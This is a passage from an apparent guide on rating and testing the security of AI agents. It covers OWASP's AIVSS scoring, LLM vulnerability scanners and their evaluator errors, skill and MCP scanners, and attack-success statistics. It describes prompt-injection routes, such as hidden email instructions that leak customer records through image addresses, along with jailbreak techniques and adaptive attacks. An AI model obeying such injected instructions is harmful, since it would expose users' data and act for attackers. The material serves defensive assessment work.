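B gets no points for its tools because OWASP's scale gives none for read-only tools, even though B's search tool can open 40,000 customer records. The scale also has no factor for a screen that loads external images. The CVSS part of the score has to account for both.

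The assessor then calculates the increase, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and the final score:

*AARS* = (10 − *CVSS*) × (*F* / 10) × *ThM*

*AIVSS* = (*CVSS* + *AARS*) × *MF*

*F* is the sum of the ten factors. *ThM*, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets it almost as high as the value for real attacks because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and need little further work. *MF*, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

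In one OWASP example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant over many conversations, until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is just 2.1. The assistant gets one point each for language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, half a point for autonomy and zero for the other factors, for a total of 6.5. This adds (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 to the CVSS score, giving a final score of 7.1, which is high.

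This result depends on giving the assistant the full point for language, which OWASP's rubric reserves for agents whose prompts drive tools. This assistant has no relevant tools. Giving it half a point instead would reduce the sum to 6.0 and the score to 6.7, which is medium.

The base score of 2.1 is also questionable. OWASP counts the attacker's own messages as user interaction, but that CVSS metric covers only people other than the attacker. Correcting this would raise the score, so the underlying flaw is more serious than the example suggests.

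### How the formula pushes scores together

With no mitigation, the two equations reduce to a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10:

*AIVSS* = (1 − *w*) × *CVSS* + *w* × 10, where *w* = (*F* / 10) × *ThM*

A flaw's score moves closer to 10 as the system becomes more agentic. If all ten factors are 1 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 ends up at 9.8 and one with a score of 9.4 ends up at 10.0, which shrinks the gap between them from 7.3 points to 0.2.

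OWASP's examples show the same effect. Their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven of the ten are rated critical and the other three high. The lowest factor sum is 6.5, and at that level a CVSS score of 1.8 is enough for a high rating. OWASP may have picked serious cases deliberately, since each example illustrates one of its core risks for agents. But such ratings would do little to help a company with many such agents decide what to fix first.

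For the support assistant, the assessor would need new base scores because AIVSS does not accept CVSS 3.1 scores. Suppose the new scores are 5 for A, 9 for B and 9.5 for C. The AIVSS scores would then be 6.0, 9.3 and 9.8. A, the least dangerous deployment, gets the largest increase, about 1.0 compared with 0.3 for each of the others, because its base score is furthest below the maximum. B and C are still in the same band.

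An earlier version, AIVSS 0.5, had a different problem. It averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers, so adding agent factors could make a serious flaw look less serious. *Beyond the Mandate*, the analysis of a payment protocol for agents, used this version to score an attack that reused a payment authorisation. The attack had a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0, and its final score was 6.3. The version 0.8 formula would give 9.3 with the same inputs, so an AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number.

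The formula also gives every factor equal weight, so the ability to issue refunds can add no more to the score than incomplete logs can. OWASP publishes a separate table showing which factors matter most for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it.

Mitigation has a cruder effect, because it multiplies the whole score. Strong defences cap every flaw's score at 6.7, which is medium, and partial defences cap it at 8.3. OWASP's definition of partial includes defences that nobody has tested against realistic attacks, so an untested filter is enough to rule out a critical rating.

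In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses an agent's code-generation tools to infect internal systems. The AIVSS score is 9.9 with no defences, 8.2 with partial ones and 6.6 with strong ones. The 6.6 score is well below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". An assessor could also count the same defence twice. Adding human approval to Deployment C, for example, would lower its autonomy factor, and the assessor might then enter the approval again as a mitigation.

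### OWASP's advice on using the scores

OWASP acknowledges several of these limits. It advises assessors to use the severity bands and ignore small differences within them, so scores of 9.4 and 9.7 should have the same priority. It also warns against averaging scores across flaws, because a one-point difference does not represent the same amount of harm everywhere on the scale. Using the bands is a sensible way to avoid false precision, but it makes the ranking problem worse because all seven critical examples then have equal priority.

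For flaws like the one whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP recommends constraining the agent, since most of the score comes from the deployment. If the company limits the assistant's memory to one session and stops it from changing its own goals, the factor sum falls from 6.5 to 5.0 and the score from 7.1 to 5.9. This advice is useful for prompt injection, which may never have a complete fix.

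Constraints lower the formula's score much less when the CVSS score is already high. In the code-generation example, reducing the factor sum from 9.0 to zero would lower the score only from 9.9 to 9.4. An agent without the tools in that example could do far less damage, so the assessor has to recalculate the CVSS score as well.

OWASP calls the minimum mitigation factor of 0.67 provisional. The framework's designers agreed on the value, and OWASP plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, based on SSVC, to use alongside the scores. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, hosts a draft decision table for AIVSS. The table's highest impact level includes threats to public safety or to an organisation's survival, which would at least let an assessor consider the size of a loss directly.

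### Do assessors agree, and do the scores match real harm?

*Beyond the Mandate* tested how closely raters agree on the severity of threats to the payment protocol. After two practice examples, eight people from universities and industry each rated 15 of 25 threats, filling in 11 CVSS metrics and ten agent factors per threat. The researchers then calculated the scores. Pairs of raters put the same threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. Of the 120 ratings, 111 fell in the same band as the original assessment.

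This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The raters had a detailed rubric and a fixed description of each system, and the researchers, not the raters, set the threat multiplier and mitigation factor. Two people can also disagree about several factors and still arrive at the same broad band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.98.

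The test used the averaging formula from version 0.5, so it does not directly validate version 0.8. Agreement might well be higher with the newer formula, though partly because more threats would score as critical. The reused payment authorisation would go from medium to critical. Another threat in the study, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the user signs a payment, would also become critical, with its score rising from 7.2 to 9.4.

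The mitigation factor may be harder to agree on. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating for 60% of the controls and differed by at most one level for 96.7%. Most disagreements were about controls that were described in the documentation but had no separate evidence of being in place.

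AIVSS assessors face a similar question when they choose between partial and strong mitigation. The study had only two assessors and used a different scale, so its 60% figure may not apply to AIVSS. But a disagreement of one level would matter a great deal in AIVSS, since each step in the mitigation factor moves the flaw in the code-generation example into a different severity band.

Neither study compared its ratings with actual losses, so the agreement figures do not show whether a flaw rated 9 causes more harm than one rated 6.

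The outcome scales can be roughly compared with real events. Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from journalists, users and researchers, and linked 320 of its 1,130 incidents to vendors in their study. Most incidents involved unsafe content, which Microsoft assesses separately and Red Hat does not count as a security vulnerability. The database probably overstates the share of such cases, because an offensive chatbot reply is easier to notice than a leak of customer records. Even so, a company that uses either scale needs another way to rate harmful content, including false summaries like Deployment A's.

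## Running automated scanners and reading their reports

A severity score is based on the assumption that the attack works on the product being assessed. Running a scanner is usually the easiest way to start checking this. The percentages in the scanner's report are easy to misread because they depend on the attacks it sends and its criteria for success, as well as on the target.

### How a scanner works

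*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024) compares four scanners and finds that they share a basic design. Each test suite is a set of attacker-evaluator pairs. The attacker supplies prompts meant to draw out a bad response, the evaluator checks whether each prompt worked, and the scanner adds up the results.

The paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the structure of Garak, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA. A "generator" is whatever produces the text under test, which can be a bare model or a whole application. "Probes" supply the attacks, each aimed at one kind of weakness, such as repeating training data. "Buffs" vary the attacks, for instance by paraphrasing them, and "detectors" evaluate the responses. After a run, Garak writes a log of every prompt, response and decision, a shorter log of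 the attacks that succeeded, and a summary page.

The attacks can be fixed or generated. Fixed attacks come from a stored list, so two scans send exactly the same text. Generated attacks come from a second model, which can adapt them to the target. Microsoft's PyRIT can continue a conversation with the target until the evaluator reports a success or the scanner reaches a limit. Giskard takes a description of the application and writes attacks to suit it.

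Evaluators also come in two kinds, string-matching and model-based. Suppose a scanner sends the support assistant an email with a hidden line telling it to put the word "pineapple" in its summary. A string-matching evaluator searches the summary for "pineapple". It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time. But if the assistant writes "The email also asks me to say pineapple, which I have ignored", the evaluator counts a failed attack as a success. A model-based evaluator reads the email, the summary and a written definition of success, and answers yes or no. It would probably get this case right, but it costs more to run and can misapply its instructions.

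### Four scanners, four different results

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran Garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts. They also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand to check the evaluators. The table shows the share of jailbreak attempts that each scanner reported as successful.

| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
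|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Command R is the weakest of the four models according to three of the scanners, but the second most resistant according to PyRIT. Evaluator error explains only part of the gap between Garak's 73% and PyRIT's 8%. Brokman and colleagues put the margin of error on Garak's figure at about 17 percentage points, which would still leave it at 56%. Most of the difference probably comes from the attacks, since the two scanners sent different prompts. PyRIT is closer to a toolkit than a finished test, and the researchers warn that getting good attacks from it takes a lot of work on the instructions. A company that ran only PyRIT could have thought Command R was fairly safe.

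The evaluators still made many mistakes. In the worst case, Garak reported a 23% success rate with a 26-point margin of error. The researchers equate that margin with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

One mistake came from a crude rule in Giskard that treated any response containing the word "unethical" as a refusal. When a jailbroken model responded that it was "able and willing to make unethical content", the evaluator recorded the attack as a failure and missed a real weakness. Another mistake involved a model-based evaluator, also in Giskard. The target correctly refused to explain how to hack a school's computers, but the model that writes Giskard's test requirements had generated an unfounded requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems. The refusal did not include one, so the evaluator counted it as a successful attack and reported a weakness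 that did not exist.

### Are current evaluators better?

Members of the same group at Fujitsu later checked a newer version of Garak, 0.13.2, in *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). They found that 82% of Garak's built-in evaluators still followed fixed rules. They sent 25 categories of attack to three models, including GPT-5-mini, and collected about 23,000 responses. They evaluated the same responses twice, once with Garak's own evaluators and once with a language model, Grok 4.1, using a general definition of success, so any difference in the results came from the evaluators.

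Garak's evaluators and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.2, to decide which was right. By that standard, Garak's evaluators were correct 72% of the time in the 22 categories, and Grok was correct 89% of the time. The gap was widest where success depends on what the response means. For requests to write malware, Garak's rules were right 21% of the time and Grok 95%. Fixed rules work well when success means producing a particular string, and Garak's did better than Grok in four categories. In one of these, which tests whether a model repeats its training data, Garak's rules scored 88% and Grok 79%.

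These accuracy figures are approximate because GPT-5.2, which judged the responses, also makes mistakes. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 93% of a sample of 200 responses.

Better evaluation was cheap in this test. The scan cost just under $15, and using Grok throughout added $5.25. Replacing only the few worst evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents. The highest accuracy, 89.9%, came from replacing 17 of the evaluators.

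*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a good reason not to trust model-based evaluators too much. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the decisions of four specialised judge models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

The errors also made some attacks look stronger than they were. One method generates up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps a response that the judge flags. Each extra attempt raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of a real success. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

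The near-chance result conflicts less with Grok's 89% than it seems to. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal scan. The four judges' poor results therefore apply mainly to borderline responses, although assessors most need help with those. The four judges were also older, specialised models.

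Adding more judges may not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote among three models was slightly less accurate than Grok alone.

### Why most reported successes can be false

Suppose the invented company runs 1,000 attacks and 50 of them succeed. The evaluator catches 80% of the real successes and wrongly flags 10% of the failures as successes.

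| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flagged it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Evaluator did not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| **Total** | **50** | **950** | **1,000** |

The report shows 135 successes, a rate of 13.5%, when the true rate is 5%. Only 40 of the 135 are real, even though the evaluator judges 895 of the 1,000 attacks correctly, which is about as accurate as Grok was in Garak. Failed attacks outnumber successful ones by 19 to 1, so a modest error rate on the failures produces more false positives than there are real successes.

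The company can correct the overall rate if it knows how often the evaluator is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

*true rate* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

*p* is the reported rate, *q*₁ is the share of real successes the evaluator catches, and *q*₀ is the share of failures it correctly leaves unflagged. In the example, that gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7, or 5%.

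The same evaluator can also make a very weak system look better than it is. If 600 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded, it would flag 480 of them and 40 of the 400 failures, for a reported rate of 52%. With these error rates, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below one third, as is likely for a well-defended product, and too low when the true rate is above one third.

To find *q*₀ and *q*₁, someone has to label responses by hand. Suppose the company takes 100 real successes and 100 failures from earlier scans, and the evaluator correctly classifies exactly 80% of the successes and 90% of the failures. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of zero to about 12%. Labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 narrows the interval to roughly 1% to 9%. In this example, extra failures help more than extra successes because most of the uncertainty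 comes from the false alarms.

The correction works badly with a weak evaluator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero. If an evaluator correctly identified 60% of successes and 55% of failures, the denominator would be 0.15, and a one-point error in the reported rate would become an error of almost seven points in the corrected rate.

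Somebody has to read the flagged responses to identify the 40 real successes, because no formula can. At two minutes each, 135 responses take four and a half hours, which is manageable. The 10 missed attacks are much harder to find, because a random sample of 100 unflagged responses would contain only about one of them. For rating severity, one confirmed leak of a customer's record matters more than the percentage, because it proves that the attack path exists.

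### Scanners for agent skills and tool servers

Some scanners examine the packages a company adds to its agent, instead of sending prompts to a model. Many check skills, which consist of instructions and sometimes scripts. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw assistant, shows scan results next to each skill.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners on 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446, so their results differed on the other 23,702, or 38% of all the skills. Two people with software security experience then judged a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scan results.

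| Scanner | Concerning skills that it flagged | Other skills that it correctly passed | Flags that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Rule-based code analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines | 25% | 85% | 51% |

Even among the skills that no scanner flagged, the human reviewers would have sent 24% for a closer look. The sample came from just 276 skills for which the researchers had exact archived copies, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

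Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, seem to have found that most scanner warnings about skills are false alarms. They used a model to compare 2,887 skills that two scanners had both flagged with the GitHub projects they came from. Only 15, or 0.5%, still looked suspicious. A skill that runs system commands can look alarming by itself but normal in a project for managing servers.

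Xiong and Zhang wanted to know whether a skill deserved human review, for example because it could compromise privacy, while Holzbauer and colleagues were looking for malicious skills. A carelessly written skill that exposes a password would therefore be a problem in the first study but not in the second. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious skill.

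Scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that the registry classed as malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector raised warnings about only 7% of those skills, but about 75% of the skills classed as merely suspicious. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched four scanners' reports on 386 skills to a common list of attack mechanisms, and found that 80% of the combinations of skill and mechanism appeared in only one scanner's reports. A company that acted only when most of its scanners agreed would therefore ignore most of their findings. In one case, a skill for sending voice messages passed an access token to a script as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this as high severity and blocked the skill, but the other three let it through.

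A clean result may be very weak evidence that a skill is safe. In one of the test sets in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. If 2% of the skills in a registry were malicious, a scan with those error rates would lower that share only to 1.97% among the skills that passed.

Tool servers have similar problems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares three scanners on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two experts found no flaws of this kind.

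| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Sound servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 64% | 43% |
| Cisco's MCP scanner | 73% | 25% |
| VIPER-MCP | 8% | 0% |

Cisco's scanner did badly because it relied on the tools' descriptions, and the flaws were in the code that handles the values a model supplies. The port-checking tool, for example, pasted a port number into a system command. VIPER-MCP traces model-supplied values through the code, then has an agent call the tool. It reports a flaw only if the attack has a visible effect.

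VIPER-MCP's developers ran this comparison themselves, and it may have favoured their tool. Of the 130 known flaws, 63 came from earlier public records. The other 67 may be flaws that VIPER-MCP itself discovered, since its discoveries were assigned the same number of CVEs. If so, the tool missed 10 of the 63 flaws that other people had found, or 16%, which is still far better than its rivals.

A server can also change while keeping the same name, so a scan in March may not apply to the version running in June. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) studies such changes. The researchers manually checked 42 of their scanner's findings for each of seven types, because accuracy varies by type. Of the 42 findings about software components without a fixed version number, 39 were correct. An assessor with time to check only some findings could use such figures to decide where to start.

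"No finding" can also mean that the scanner produced no verdict. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested scanners that look for dangerous code inside stored model files. One of them, ModelScan, made no mistakes on the groups of files it classified, but it classified only 67 of the 135 groups. Counting the other 68 as passes would have been badly misleading.

### What a checklist of prompts misses

Even with a perfect evaluator, a scanner's results cover only what it tests. If the invented company connects a scanner directly to the model that its three deployments share, the report will be the same for all three, say 50 successes in 1,000 attacks. The scan doesn't include the customer records, the refund tool or the employee's screen.

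| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the bare model | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| What one success could do in the product | Falsify a summary | Leak customer records | Leak records, pay refunds and send emails |
| What a test has to observe | The summary | Record searches and outgoing web requests | As B, plus refunds and sent emails |

Scanning the complete assistant is better, and Garak allows this because its generator can be an application. But an evaluator that reads only the assistant's visible answer can still miss the attack. In Deployment B, the employee might see an accurate summary of a complaint about a late parcel while an image address sends another customer's phone number to the attacker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem with agents that reply politely while leaking data through a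 tool call, and notes that PyRIT can now score tool calls instead of text.

*CART* (2026), an automated testing system, gives an agent mock tools for email, files, databases and web access, which record every call and return prepared answers. A planted marker, called a canary, shows whether the agent followed an injected instruction. The company could test Deployment B similarly by adding a made-up customer to a test copy of its records and checking whether that customer's address reaches a web server the company controls.

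Mock tools show what an agent tries to do, but not what the real system would allow. A mock refund tool might accept £5,000 when the real one stops at £100, and a mock record search might return one prepared customer when the real account can open all 40,000. Other parts of the real system are also missing from the test. A standard list of prompts would not have included the Microsoft Teams service that carried data out in the EchoLeak attack, because that route depended on how Microsoft had connected its own products.

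Checklists also tend to miss harm that builds up over several acceptable steps. Suppose a stranger writes to Deployment C, gives another customer's name and asks where a parcel is going. The assistant searches for the customer, writes a reply that includes the delivery address and sends it to the stranger. Each step is routine for a support assistant, so a test that checks one action at a time would pass all three, even though together they reveal a customer's home address to someone who shouldn't have it. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents, includes attacks that split a forbidden task into harmless-looking tool calls in this way.

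Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing test suites leave out. They turned the unsafe behaviour in three agent safety benchmarks into short rules, such as checks the agent must make before acting. After adding these rules to the agent's instructions, they generated new situations using the same tools, and more than 20% still led to unsafe actions. Many of the situations involved no attacker, only a problem such as an ambiguous request or an out-of-date account number for a payment.

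The 20% result shows that fixing everything a benchmark finds can leave many other problems with the same tools. It is not a failure rate for current products, because the main tests used small, older models such as GPT-4o-mini, a model decided which actions were unsafe, and the researchers designed the situations to find gaps.

### What scanners are good for

Scanners can check far more code than people can. VIPER-MCP's developers ran it on 39,884 code repositories and found 106 previously unknown flaws, each confirmed by a working attack. The scanner took about 15 minutes per server. A person who spent an hour on each repository would need about 20 working years to review them all. Cost is rarely an obstacle either. Holzbauer and colleagues paid about one cent to compare a skill with its surrounding project.

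Repeatability may matter more to a company that has already launched its product. If the company keeps the attacks and the evaluator fixed and records all the version numbers, it can run the same scan after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests building automated attacks into the development process to find new weaknesses as the system changes.

An imperfect evaluator is good enough for this purpose if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the company rewrites its system prompt and the reported success rate rises from 13.5% to 20.5%. With the error rates from the earlier example, the true rate has risen from 5% to (0.205 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 15%. The reported rate grew by only about half while the true rate tripled, because false alarms inflate both reported figures. Even a small rise in the reported rate can deserve attention.

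Comparing two scans is less reliable when the company has changed the model between them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' accuracy varied with the model whose responses they were judging, so the company should label a new sample of responses by hand before comparing the scans.

Scanners also include many old attacks that anyone can download. If one of these attacks gets Deployment C to pay a refund to a stranger, the company should fix the problem before launch, whatever the overall success rate.

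## Measuring how often an attack succeeds

Suppose the invented company sends 100 emails containing hidden instructions to a test copy of Deployment B. In 20 cases, a made-up customer's address reaches the company's own web server, so the attack success rate is 20%. The company can check the server's log to see whether each attack worked, which avoids most evaluator error.

With only 100 trials, chance could easily have moved the result by several points. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a percentage, gives a 95% interval of 13% to 29%. Sending 400 emails would roughly halve the interval's width. But the company could not learn from a larger sample whether its test emails resemble those of real attackers, or whether it can fairly compare its 20% with another product's 5%.

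### What the percentage measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for future patients. To define that probability, a tester has to specify a three-part "probabilistic threat model". The researchers developed this model for jailbreaks, but it also suits prompt injection.

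| Part | What it specifies | Example for Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | Exactly which outcomes count as a success | A customer's address or phone number reaches an outside server |
| Distribution of goals | What attackers want, and how common each goal is | Half want one person's details, and half want as many records as possible |
| Conditions | The attacker's resources, knowledge and limits | One email, with no knowledge of the system prompt |

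Two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. If the company allows one email per attack when it tests its old model and ten when it tests the new one, the two rates measure different things, however many trials it runs. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

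A measured success rate can be invalid because some test prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such requests may score badly without being unsafe. Errors by the judge that scores the responses can also distort comparisons between systems. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on both gives them measured rates of 46% and 60%.

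The distribution of goals is the hardest part to specify for a security test, because attackers choose their own goals and the company can only guess at them. Reporting a separate success rate for each goal reduces the problem. If the injection worked in 35% of attempts to steal one person's details and 5% of attempts to steal records in bulk, the average of 20% would describe neither threat well.

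### Repeated attempts

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The confidence interval for the single-attempt rate, 13% to 29%, becomes 76% to 97% for ten attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. Suppose the company's 100 test emails used ten different wordings, ten times each. Each wording might have worked twice, or two wordings might have worked every time and the other eight never. Both give 20 successes in 100, but in the second case an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times has only a 20% chance of success, while one who tries all ten wordings is certain to succeed.

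The company can tell these cases apart only if it records the results for each wording. In the second case, its confidence interval is also far too narrow, because repeating an email that always works adds no information. The test has effectively produced two successes in ten, which gives a Wilson interval of 6% to 51%.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker may learn from a failure and write a better email, or the company may notice the failed attack and block the sender. The 89% figure includes neither effect.

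Published results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, show how inaccurate the independence formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong injection succeeded 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan.

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
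| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but inaccurate for 100, probably because the model resisted some attacks almost every time and others much less reliably, so extra attempts mostly repeated what had already failed. Still, the attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt and 63% with 100. The second figure is more relevant to a mailbox that accepts email from anyone.

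### How repetition distorts comparisons

The number of attempts can make one attack look much stronger than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss Generation Exploitation, a jailbreak that changes the settings a model uses to choose its words. Its developers reported a success rate of 89% against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the prompt.

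However, they generated 392 responses per harmful request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with GCG. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses will succeed about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the work on two Llama 2 models with 100 harmful requests. They tried 49 combinations of settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each combination. One of the settings was temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

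The success rate for single responses stayed at about 20% under almost every combination of settings, changing only at the highest temperatures. The rate rose with temperature, however, when a request counted as successful if any of its 49 responses worked. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on any one try, while giving a small chance of success to others that had almost never succeeded. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-response average, but over 49 tries even a small chance often produces at least one success.

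They also tested plain repetition as an alternative to jailbreaking, sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, with about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first check that it beats plain repetition.

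Llama 2 is an old model, and these rates do not carry over to current ones, but the lesson about counting still applies. The invented company should test Deployment B with the live product's settings and report the success rate for one, ten and 100 attempts next to the CVSS score.

### Attackers who adapt

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence and write new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. The defences included changing the prompt, retraining the model, filtering its input or output, and relying on a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know.

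For most of the attacks, the researchers used software that proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the best candidates. They also ran a contest with more than 500 people. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority. Two of the defences that changed the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

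These attackers could use a great deal of computing power, and against some filters they could see how confident the filter was that each prompt was malicious. An outsider who emails the invented company gets less feedback. Deployment A sends nothing back. In Deployment B, a request to the outsider's server confirms a success but doesn't show why other emails failed. Deployment C can send replies, which may reveal more. If the company uses a publicly available model, the outsider could also practise on a private copy of the assistant.

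The 90% figure therefore doesn't predict how often attacks on a support mailbox would succeed, but it does show that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues go further and say that no such test can prove a defence robust, since the most a tester can do is try hard to break it and fail.

A fixed list can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's account of how it tested the model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the requests in one set of biology jailbreaks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI explains that attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, so low scores for those models were expected. Sol's score is therefore not a fair measure of its general resistance. Astra's high score is more convincing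 because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data.

Until recently, people were the best adaptive attackers. On a selected group of tests, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. OpenAI has since trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by having it compete against models that learn to resist it. According to The Decoder, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The two results come from different tests, and the humans had a large advantage in the first because it pooled the efforts of hundreds of people. Even so, assessors can no longer assume that an automated attacker is weaker than a human one.

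### Current figures for prompt injection

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to measure how well its models resist indirect injection. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the system card on 22 September 2026, with their results in a chart. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the values as 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, citing an analysis of the card by the blog CellCog.

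The table converts these figures into attack success rates and adds results from Gray Swan's tests. The Claude Opus figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, except those for the adaptive attack on coding, which come from VentureBeat.

| Model | What the attacker targeted | Attempts | Attack success rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agents reading outside content | 1 | 3.77% | OpenAI |
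| GPT-6 Luna | Agents reading outside content | 1 | 4.20% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | Agents reading outside content | 1 | 2.87% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Agents reading outside content | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 27.0% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use and computer use | 15 | 8.5% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General injection test | 15 | 5.5% | Gray Swan |
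| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test | 15 | 2.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | Anthropic, using a Gray Swan tool |

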